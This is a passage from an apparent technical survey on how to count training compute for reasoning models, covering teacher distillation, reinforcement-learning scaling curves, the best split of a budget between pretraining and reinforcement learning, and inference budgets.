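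The 32B student also beat the same base model trained with reinforcement learning alone, by 25.6 points on AIME and 7.1 on GPQA Diamond. The reinforcement learning run generated 512 answers per step, or over 5 million in total. Assuming an average of 5,000 tokens per answer, generating and training on them took about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Fine-tuning the student took roughly a third of that, not counting the compute used for the teacher.

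### A thousand examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for a much simpler method and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. That is about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at the conversion rate Epoch AI uses for this chip, or around two millionths of the student's pretraining compute.

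Choosing the examples probably took more compute than training on them. Muennighoff and colleagues had Gemini answer 59,029 questions and removed those with errors or bad formatting. They took 384 examples directly from datasets they trusted. For the rest, they kept only questions that two Qwen2.5 models both failed to solve, then sampled across subjects, favoring long reasoning traces.

They also developed budget forcing, a way to control how long the model thinks. A reasoning model writes a special token when it has finished thinking. To cut the thinking short, the program inserts that token early. To prolong it, the program blocks the token and adds the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecks its work. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then found the third after the program added "Wait".

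| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH (500 problems) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| R1's 32B student | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

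On AIME, fine-tuning on the thousand examples raised the number of correct answers from 8 to 15 out of 30. Budget forcing added two more, a gain well within sampling error. Muennighoff and colleagues generated one answer per question, always choosing the most likely next token. DeepSeek avoided this method because it made long-reasoning models repeat themselves and gave unstable scores. The evidence that fine-tuning helped is stronger, because it also raised the score on 500 MATH problems by 8.6 points.

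Bespoke-32B had the best AIME score in this comparison among models with public weights and public training data. Its developers trained it on 17 times as many examples as s1 and used R1 as the teacher.

### Adding reinforcement learning to a student

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which has 14 billion parameters, was trained on the output of OpenAI's o3-mini and then given a short stage of reinforcement learning. That stage had 90 steps, each with 64 questions and eight answers per question. Epoch AI estimates from a graph that the answers averaged about 10,000 tokens, which gives 460 million tokens and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This is less than 0.01% of the model's pretraining compute and about 1/15,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for R1's reinforcement learning.

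Epoch AI calls Phi-4-reasoning's exam scores impressive, and concludes that a high score is weak evidence of how much compute a developer spent on reasoning training. Phi-4-reasoning was trained on o3-mini's answers, and OpenAI had already spent the compute to train o3-mini to reason.

Nvidia used the same training sequence on a much larger scale. It trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a 253-billion-parameter model derived from Llama 3.1 405B, on R1's output and then applied about 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI describes the model's scores as comparable to those of R1 and o1. A student model can therefore score about as well as its teacher, at least when it starts from a strong base model and has reinforcement learning of its own.

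### What the base model and the teacher each contribute

The thousand examples used to train s1 seem far too few to teach a model much mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the pretrained model already had a latent ability to reason. On this view, the examples only show the model how to use that ability by working at length and checking its steps.

The s1 results support this, since the student's AIME score nearly doubled even though an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the traces correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong solutions because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. Training on all 59,000 traces brought no substantial further gain. However, a wrong solution to a hard problem can contain many sound steps, so the traces may also have taught some mathematics.

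Choosing the thousand examples at random, or by length or variety alone, lowered the AIME score by around 30% on average. This is presumably a relative drop, since losing 30 points would put the student below Qwen's score before this training. The drop suggests that the examples did more than switch on an existing ability, because almost any thousand should have been enough for that. Practice at the exam could also account for part of s1's gain, since the pool of questions included AIME problems from 1983 to 2021, though the researchers removed questions that overlapped with the test.

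Comparing distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model gives a better idea of how much the teacher adds. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) describes an experiment at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in which reinforcement learning on 8,000 MATH problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME score from 16.7% to 33.3%. R1's 7B student, which started from the same model, reached 55.5%. At 32B, reinforcement learning reached 47.0% and distillation reached 72.6%.

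In both cases, training on the teacher's solutions raised the base model's score over 20 points more than training on its own attempts did. Longer or better reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gap, especially in the small Hong Kong experiment. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model stays ahead of its base even when both get many attempts at each problem, which also suggests that the teacher supplies solutions the base would rarely or never find.

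The number of traces matters too. On AIME, training on s1's thousand traces closed about half the gap between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's 26.7% and the 72.6% scored by R1's 32B student. This comparison is rough because the two students had different teachers and started from different versions of Qwen. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether a thousand examples could match the larger set. Most plausibly, a few traces bring out long reasoning in a well-prepared base model, while hundreds of thousands also teach it new ways to solve problems.

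Pretraining data affects how much a student gains from the same traces. The 7B student, built on a mathematics model, beat the Llama-based 8B student by 5.1 points on AIME and 3.7 on MATH, but the two scored about the same on GPQA Diamond. The 32B Qwen student lost to the 70B Llama student on GPQA Diamond but beat it on AIME, and neither AIME result could be predicted from parameter counts alone.

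The choice of teacher seems to matter at least as much. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B are the same size and were trained on the same number of examples. Sky-T1 learned from QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 50.0% on AIME, and Bespoke-32B learned from R1, which scored 79.8%. Bespoke-32B outscored Sky-T1 by 20 points on AIME and 10.6 on MATH. On MATH, Sky-T1 scored slightly below Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct without this training. The two training sets may also have used different questions.

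Muennighoff and colleagues later replaced the Gemini traces with traces from R1 to make s1.1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). The share of correct traces rose to 63.0%, and they describe the resulting model as better.

### Counting the teacher's compute

To place a student on a score curve, one has to decide whose training compute to count. With C_S for the student's pretraining, the total is

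C = C_S + 6N_S·E·D + g·C_gen + w·C_T

where N_S is the student's parameter count, D the number of tokens in the traces, and E the number of passes over them. C_gen is the compute used to generate the traces, and C_T the compute used to train the teacher. Setting g to 0 leaves out trace generation, and setting it to 1 includes it. The weight w is the share of the teacher's training charged to the student, from 0 to 1.

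For R1's 32B student, the inputs are as follows:

- **Student pretraining.** Qwen2.5-32B has 32.5 billion parameters. With the 18 trillion tokens Alibaba reports for the Qwen2.5 series, C_S is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- **Tuning.** One pass over 4.3 billion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. DeepSeek made two to three passes, so tuning took 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹, still under 0.1% of pretraining.
- **Trace generation.** Writing the traces that DeepSeek kept took about 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, at two operations for each of the 37 billion parameters R1 uses per token. DeepSeek also generated solutions that it discarded. It reports 5,000 chip-hours for creating the data, which could be as much as 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.
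- **Teacher training.** Pretraining V3-Base took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of 6 × 10²³ for R1's reinforcement learning gives 3.9 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek's later figure of 147,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, the data and R1 suggests only about 1.6 × 10²³ for all three, which would lower the teacher's total to 3.4 × 10²⁴.

Pretraining the smallest student took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, one twenty-third of the compute used to train the teacher. The table uses the higher estimates for trace generation and for the teacher. Totals are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, and each multiple is the total divided by the compute used for the student's own training.

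| Compute counted | 32B student | Multiple | 1.5B student | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student only | 3.50 | 1.0 | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| Student and trace generation | 3.51 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 1.03 |
| Student, traces and a sixth of the teacher | 4.16 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 4.9 |
| Student, traces and the whole teacher | 7.41 | 2.1 | 4.08 | 24 |

The 32B student took nearly as much compute to train as its teacher, R1. Since R1 uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, the student needs only about 12% less compute per token when answering. It is smaller mainly in the memory it uses. The 1.5B student uses about a twenty-fourth of R1's compute per token, and its position on the score curve depends heavily on how one counts the teacher's compute.

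Suppose ordinary models gain 20 points on some exam per tenfold increase in training compute. Adding all of the teacher's training compute to the 1.5B student's own raises the score expected of an ordinary model with that much compute by 28 points. A student that scored 25 points above the expected score for its own compute would then be 3 points below the new one. Adding only a sixth of the teacher's compute raises the expected score by 14 points. For the 32B student, the increases are about 6.5 points with all of the teacher's compute and 1.5 with a sixth.

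The choice of how much of the teacher's compute to count also changes the slope of the students' own curve. AIME accuracy rises by 43.7 points between the 1.5B and 32B students. Per tenfold increase in compute, the gain is about 33 points counting only the students' compute, about 62 with a sixth of the teacher's compute added to each student's, and about 170 with all of it added. The slope steepens because adding the same large amount to both totals brings them closer together on a logarithmic axis. The last figure is therefore almost no guide to what a larger student would gain.

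Which total to use depends on the question. The student's own compute is the relevant total when asking what score a model with a given amount of pretraining can reach once suitable traces exist. Adding trace generation gives the compute needed by a developer who already has the teacher and wants another student. Adding all of the teacher's training compute as well gives the amount needed to produce the first such student from scratch.

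Assigning each of the six student models one-sixth of R1's training compute gives an estimate of the family's average compute per model, but the fraction is arbitrary. DeepSeek would have trained R1 even without the students, and the share shrinks whenever someone trains another student on R1's output. An equal division also assigns as much of R1's compute to the 1.5B student as to the 70B one.

The rule hardly matters when the student's base model took a lot of compute to pretrain. Llama-Nemotron Ultra's base model, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so adding all of R1's training compute raises Ultra's total by only about 10%.

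### Distillation scaling laws

Whether training a teacher is worth the compute depends on how else that compute would be used. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues studied this question for distillation during pretraining in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). Their student models learned from the probabilities a teacher gave to every possible next token, rather than from written solutions. For example, if a sentence could continue with "cat" or "dog", the student learned the probability the teacher gave to each.

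They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and measured their loss in predicting text. Their law for the student's loss L_S is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

Here L_T is the teacher's loss, and N_S and D_S are the student's parameters and training tokens. L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached if trained on the same number of tokens without a teacher. The other symbols are constants fitted to the experiments. The long expression after L_T measures how far the student falls short of copying its teacher, and it shrinks as the student grows or trains on more tokens. The law predicted losses to within about 1%.

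A teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, L_T. A better teacher improves the student up to a point, beyond which its predictions are too hard for the student to copy and the student gets worse, an effect called the capacity gap. Under the law, this gap comes from a difference in how well the teacher and student can learn, and size is only one cause of that difference.

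Busbridge and colleagues also considered whether to count the compute used to train the teacher, to run it during distillation, both or neither. When they counted the teacher's training, ordinary pretraining always gave a student of the same size a lower loss for the same total compute. Distillation was more efficient only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a compute threshold that rose with the student's size. Beyond that threshold, ordinary pretraining matched it even when the teacher's compute was not counted.

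This law cannot be applied directly to R1's students because they were trained on R1's traces after pretraining, and DeepSeek had selected those traces for correct answers, which a teacher's raw probabilities do not guarantee. Text-prediction loss is also a poor guide to how much a few billion tokens of worked solutions raise AIME scores. Nobody has shown that spending the compute used for R1 on more pretraining would have raised the 1.5B student's score to 28.9%. The law's general lesson about compute probably still applies, and a developer who needs a single small model would rarely train a teacher the size of R1 just to produce it.

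### Undisclosed teachers

Counting the teacher's training compute requires knowing which model was the teacher and how much compute its developer used. Microsoft disclosed that Phi-4-reasoning learned from o3-mini, but OpenAI has not published o3-mini's training compute. Google has not published the training compute of Gemini, s1's teacher, either. Sky-T1's teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, was released without a description of its training, so it may have had a teacher of its own.

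People sometimes dispute whether a model had a teacher at all. In January 2025, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". Days later, Mercer and colleagues wrote that they had seen no further analysis or confirmation. In the current version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek denies deliberately adding synthetic data from OpenAI's models during the final phase of V3-Base's pretraining, though the web pages it collected contained some answers from those models.

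Undisclosed distillation can make a developer's pretraining look more efficient than it is. Suppose two companies pretrain identical 1.5B models, and one then trains its model on a teacher's reasoning traces without disclosing it. Anyone plotting AIME scores against pretraining compute would attribute the difference to better data or design. If the baseline model itself learned from a teacher, as V3 did, the comparison can instead understate the gain. This is one reason Epoch AI considers any compute-equivalent gain from V3 to R1 hard to interpret.

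## Scaling laws that combine pretraining and reinforcement learning

A reasoning model's score depends on the compute used for both pretraining and reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning uses only a tiny share of the compute, including it in the total hardly moves the model along a logarithmic compute axis. But by 2026, at least one developer was using more compute for post-training than had gone into pretraining its base model. Predicting such a model's score requires a formula that treats pretraining and reinforcement learning compute as separate inputs.

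### How much compute reasoning training uses

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. This corresponds to about 2 trillion generated tokens. Generating each token takes two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes six more, so the total is 8 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. In their work on synthetic arithmetic, Zhang and colleagues count ten operations instead of eight, presumably because GRPO also runs a reference copy of the model. By their count, one token of reinforcement learning takes as much compute as 5/3 tokens of pretraining.

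The shares were far smaller for the two models trained with reinforcement learning after distillation. Llama-Nemotron Ultra's share was under 1% of its base model's pretraining compute, at roughly 10²³ FLOP (estimated from 140,000 hours on H100 chips). Phi-4-reasoning's was under 0.01%. Epoch AI doubts that much can be inferred about o1 or o3 from either figure.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower figure for DeepSeek, putting R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining. This appears to be a share of chip time, and chips do less arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning because the model has to write long answers one token at a time. In a separate study of development costs, Epoch AI assumes that pretraining reaches 15% to 35% of a chip's maximum speed and reinforcement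 learning 5% to 20%. At the middle of both ranges, 3.75% of the chip time is only about 1.9% of the FLOP. The 20% estimate is for R1, which was a separate run from R1-Zero, but a tenfold gap still shows how uncertain these estimates are.

Later disclosures point to reinforcement learning taking a much larger share of training compute. xAI said it used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* describes this training as running "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. If "pretraining scale" means equal chip time, Epoch AI's utilization ranges imply that reinforcement learning could have used between one-seventh and 1.3 times pretraining's FLOP.

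*Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the code-editor company Cursor, reports that post-training the model took more compute than pretraining its base model. For Composer 2.5, which starts from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, Cursor attributes 85% of total compute to additional training and reinforcement learning, 5.7 times the remaining 15%. The additional training may include further pretraining on code, so the share for reinforcement learning alone could be lower. Both are coding models, and neither disclosure shows how the split of compute affects exam scores.

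The shift also appears in estimates for whole companies. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Between early 2024 and late 2026, post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55% of their compute, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The later quarters are projections. The shares cover the companies' entire workload, so they do not show how compute is divided for any one model.

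Epoch AI had expected the compute used for reasoning training to reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year if it kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had from o1 to o3. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute overall, about fourfold a year. A shortage of suitable problems could slow this growth sooner.

### ScaleRL's curve for a single model

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the result of a long reinforcement learning run from its early stages. For a fixed model and fixed training data, they fitted

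R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

The symbols have these meanings:

- R is the model's pass@1 on problems held out from training.
- R₀ is its score before reinforcement learning.
- C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, in GPU-hours.
- A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited C.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
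- B sets how steeply the score rises around that point.

Since (C_mid/C)^B equals e^(−B(ln C − ln C_mid)), this is the same kind of S-curve that researchers fit to pretraining compute, except that the floor is the starting score instead of chance and the ceiling can be below 100%.

An invented model with a starting score R₀ = 0.20, a ceiling A = 0.60, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours scores 0.20 + 0.40/2 = 0.40 after 10,000 GPU-hours. Increasing compute tenfold adds 16 points, and another tenfold increase adds only 3. A second invented recipe also starts at 0.20 but has a ceiling of 0.70 and a C_mid of 40,000 GPU-hours.

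| GPU-hours | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The second recipe overtakes the first at 110,000 hours, so a developer who compared them at 10,000 hours would choose the worse one for a long training run. Khatri and colleagues saw this with real methods, some of which performed better than others at small budgets but worse at large ones.

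Most of their experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model and about 53,000 mathematics problems, 1,000 of which they held out. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each held-out problem 16 times. The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. The researchers excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run from the fits because this made the fits more stable.

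They combined the best existing methods they found into a recipe called ScaleRL. To test the curve, they fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a ScaleRL run and used it to predict scores over the next 50,000. The actual scores closely followed the prediction. In shorter runs, curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours predicted scores up to 16,000 about as well. Three repeated runs gave ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02, so a smaller difference between two recipes' ceilings is weak evidence that one is better.

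### Choices that raise the ceiling

Several changes to the basic method raised the fitted ceiling. The largest measured gain, from 0.52 to 0.61, came from calculating the model's last layer in 32-bit precision. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the updates. Using 32-bit precision in the last layer reduced this mismatch.

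Changing the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into parameter updates, also helped a great deal. GRPO and its variant DAPO clip updates, so a token stops contributing once its probability has moved far enough. The replacement, CISPO, limits such a token's weight but keeps it in the update. Skipping groups of answers that were all right or all wrong brought smaller gains, as did permanently dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time. Using larger batches and raising the limit on answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score.

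Other choices mostly changed the speed of training. Sending updated parameters to the answer-generating chips immediately, instead of after a whole batch, reduced idle time and left the ceiling about the same. Different ways of scaling the advantages made little difference. Changing the number of answers per problem between 8 and 32 also made little difference when the total number of answers stayed fixed.

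But whether a choice affects the ceiling depends on the rest of the recipe. When the researchers started from full ScaleRL and undid one choice at a time, the ceiling hardly moved. Going back to DAPO's loss gave a similar ceiling but lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. The precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in this test, though it clearly helped a larger one. The researchers' summary lists the choice of training problems among the changes that mainly affect speed, but dropping easy problems raised the ceiling.

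The larger model was Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters for each token and has many more in total. It had a much higher ceiling and outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. That comparison leaves out pretraining compute, which a developer choosing between the two models would also have to count.

Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides reinforcement learning compute into generating answers, updating the model and evaluating rewards. A larger model uses more compute per token, so a fixed total allows fewer answers or fewer updates. Two runs with the same total can therefore differ considerably, and Wilhelm recommends publishing the breakdown along with the total.

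ScaleRL predicts performance on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, which is easier than predicting an exam score. In the largest runs, AIME 2024 scores rose along with the held-out scores. But in runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while held-out scores kept rising.

### A joint law from chess

ScaleRL's formula has no term for pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, added one by working with chess, where models are small enough to repeat both stages many times and a program can check every move. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters in three stages:

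1. Pretrain the model to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. Each move takes four tokens, for the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special event such as check.
2. Fine-tune it on puzzles with reasoning traces. A trace lists several ways the game might continue, arranged as a tree of moves, and the model then commits to one line of play. The traces contain no ordinary language.
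3. Apply GRPO on puzzles, with a reward of 1 if the model finds every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

They ran the third stage on models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, starting from copies with different amounts of pretraining. This gave 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, which they tested on 1,480 separate puzzles.

On the moderately hard puzzles, the results fitted the formula

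R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here R is pass@1, L is the pretrained model's loss in predicting human games, N is its parameter count, T is its number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL is the reinforcement learning compute in FLOP. The first term, f(L), is the score when C_RL equals the reference level C_ref, which is 10²⁰ FLOP, and g is the number of points the model gains for each tenfold increase in C_RL. The formula has no ceiling because most runs ended before their scores leveled off. The researchers could determine an S-curve's ceiling only for the 20-million-parameter model.

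In the formula, both the score at the reference level and the slope g depend on pretraining. Models with lower pretraining loss score higher at the reference level, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The slope is steeper for models trained on more pretraining tokens and, to a lesser extent, for larger models.

Suppose one model scores 0.40 at the reference level of 10²⁰ FLOP of reinforcement learning and gains 5 points per tenfold increase in C_RL, while a copy with longer pretraining scores 0.50 and gains 8. The copy leads by 10 points at the reference level but by only 4 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the scores are 0.30 and 0.34. The value of extra pretraining therefore depends on how much reinforcement learning follows it, and a fixed compute-equivalent gain cannot describe the effect of reinforcement learning in this range.

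### The best division of a training budget

Given a total budget, a developer should keep moving compute from one stage to the other until the last FLOP in each adds the same amount to the score. Write a for the points gained per tenfold increase in pretraining compute and g for the same quantity in reinforcement learning. At the best division,

reinforcement learning's share = g / (a + g)

Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning's best share of the budget grows as the budget increases, whereas it would stay the same if both slopes were constant. For the 20-million-parameter model, the share that gave the best measured results rose from 5% to 32%. Small budgets favored pretraining because reinforcement learning improved a weak starting model only slightly. At larger budgets, further pretraining brought diminishing returns.

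They also used the formula to compare recipes they had not trained, searching over 13 model sizes, 260 budgets up to 10²¹ FLOP and 400 ways to split each budget. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice to 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model does. A tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds four times as many points as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute at a 20% share, and about 2.6 times as many at a 28% share. The best number of pretraining tokens did not depart systematically from the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 result on dividing pretraining compute between model size and data.

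If every developer split compute optimally between pretraining and later training, the score would again depend only on total compute. In practice, the share spent after pretraining ranges from under 0.01% for Phi-4-reasoning to as much as 85% for Composer 2.5, so two models with the same total can have very different scores.

The best share of compute for reinforcement learning may not keep rising as the budget grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to divide a budget among pretraining, fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. In this model, pretraining gets the largest share, and reinforcement learning's best share grows with the budget at first and then shrinks. The rise from 20% to 28% in chess could be the first part of such a curve.

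### Pass@1 and pass@16

The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning also depends on which score a developer wants to raise. In the chess experiments, more reinforcement learning kept improving pass@1, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly for all but the smallest model. Extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more than the same compute spent on reinforcement learning. This agrees with what Yue and colleagues found for mathematics. An exam that allows one answer per question therefore justifies more reinforcement learning than a task where a program can check many attempts.

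The researchers could see why by calculating the probability a model gave every legal move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from under 5% probability into the model's top three. On other hard puzzles, it strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred, which makes the correct move less likely to appear in 16 attempts. The models' written analysis covered more candidate moves but went no deeper, and they still struggled with lines that needed more than five moves.

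The fine-tuning stage may be responsible for some of this, since Shen and colleagues always fine-tuned before applying reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to copies of a 1-billion-parameter model taken at different points in pretraining. Applying it directly raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. However, 32 answers is a fairly small number for this test, since some of the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments caught up only after hundreds.

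### Relevant pretraining data

Bansal and colleagues also provide a check on the finding that pretraining data affects the gains from reinforcement learning more than model size does. Their original model learned from 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics. Reinforcement learning worked well on GSM8K but less well on the harder MATH problems, so they tried two changes to pretraining:

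| Model | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Gain on MATH from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1 billion parameters | 50 billion | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | baseline |
| Larger model, 4 billion parameters | 50 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | not substantially larger |
| More mathematics, 1 billion parameters | 60 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | substantially larger |

Quadrupling pretraining compute by enlarging the model raised scores by similar amounts before and after reinforcement learning. Adding 20% more compute to train on text heavy in mathematics and reasoning increased the gain from reinforcement learning. Two models with equal pretraining compute can therefore respond very differently to the same reinforcement learning. The experiment does not separate the effect of the added text's relevance from that of its quantity, although 20% more ordinary text seems unlikely to have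 had such a large effect. Some of the added text may also have served as practice for the exam.

Starting reinforcement learning early in pretraining can raise a model's scores and still be a poor use of a fixed compute budget. Bansal and colleagues found that it helped after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, raising pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, while Shen and colleagues found an early start inefficient. The two studies seem to disagree mostly because they measured different things. Bansal and colleagues trained until the score stopped improving, without limiting the compute, and some of their runs that started before 10 billion tokens of pretraining did not improve at all.

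Shen and colleagues tested their law on mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model. They saved 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, fine-tuned each on worked solutions, then applied reinforcement learning. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again scored higher afterward, and the slope rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens. Because they used only one model size, they could not test the effect of size or whether the best share for reinforcement learning rises from 20% to 28% outside chess.

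### Straight lines and S-curves

ScaleRL's curve levels off and the chess formula rises without limit, so their forecasts for a large budget differ greatly, even though both can fit the same data equally well. The table compares the first invented recipe with a straight line that touches that recipe's curve at 10,000 GPU-hours and rises 23 points per tenfold increase in compute.

| GPU-hours | S-curve | Straight line |
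|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20,000 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two forms on real training runs. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base once on mathematics problems alone and once on mathematics and programming problems. They fitted both forms to the first 200 steps, where both fits had an average R² above 0.99 and were often almost indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

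After step 200, neither the straight line nor the S-curve predicted scores consistently better. The scores of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The average score of the model trained on both kinds of problems began to level off, so the S-curve predicted it better and the line increasingly overestimated it. Predictions were reliable for mathematics benchmarks and for averages over many benchmarks, but much less reliable for individual programming and planning tests.

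The researchers also offer a theoretical explanation for the similarity. In their model of training, reinforcement learning changes how often a language model chooses each strategy for solving a problem. Over a limited range, both an S-curve and a straight line closely approximate the resulting improvement. A good S-curve fit therefore does not show that a ceiling exists, or where it is. Locating a ceiling requires a training run long enough for the score curve to bend.

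### From small experiments to frontier models

The largest chess models used 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of pretraining, about 1/50,000 of what DeepSeek used for V3-Base. The mathematics check used up to about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1/1,000 of V3-Base's total. ScaleRL is closer to DeepSeek's scale in reinforcement learning, since its longest run took as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's, though on newer chips and with a much smaller model.

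The tests of these predictions also cover only small increases in compute. Khatri et al. and Cheng et al. mostly predicted scores at twice the compute used for fitting, and the longest extrapolation, for Llama 4 Scout, went from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Developers scale up reinforcement learning by much more, such as tenfold from o1 to o3 and twentyfold for Cursor's Composer 1.5. In the invented example, the S-curve and the straight line differ by at most half a point at twice the compute but by 7 points at ten times.

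Some evidence comes from a larger model, MAI-Thinking-1, which has a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion per token. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on this model brought steady gains for each proportional increase in compute over a long run. The model did not learn from other companies' models, so training on their reasoning traces can't explain the gains. It scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, so steady gains can't continue much further on that exam.

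Reinforcement learning at large companies also involves work that chess puzzles and mathematics problems do not require. Lambert points to language models that grade answers no simple program can check, and to software tasks that take a median of more than an hour and a half in Microsoft AI's training. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models' reasoning took about 20% of the inference compute it monitored. If this extra work multiplies the resources reinforcement learning needs by a constant factor, a given budget yields a lower score, but the best share of spending does not change as long as the slopes a and g stay the same. For the same reason, if the slopes are constant, the best share would be the same whether a developer counts FLOP, chip-hours or dollars.

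A frontier developer would still need to know those two slopes for its own models, data and target exams. The experiments give good reason to expect stronger and more relevant pretraining to make reinforcement learning more productive, but much less reason to expect the 28% from chess to apply. The division into two stages is also open to question. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares staged training on puzzles with a unified method at equal total compute. The unified method did better at small and large budgets, while staged training was competitive at medium budgets on puzzles like those used in training.

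## Accuracy at different inference budgets

After training ends, a model's exam score still depends on how much computation it can use on each question. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* distinguishes two main ways to use more. The model can write one longer chain of thought, checking and revising its work, or it can answer the question several times from scratch, with a rule to pick which answer to submit. A third group of methods scores unfinished solutions and continues only the promising ones, but may discard one that would have led to the right answer.

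A single chain of reasoning needs no rule for choosing between answers, but if it starts from a misreading of the question, the model has to correct the error later in the same chain. Sampling several separate answers lets the model start again each time, which helps only if the selection rule tends to pick a correct answer.

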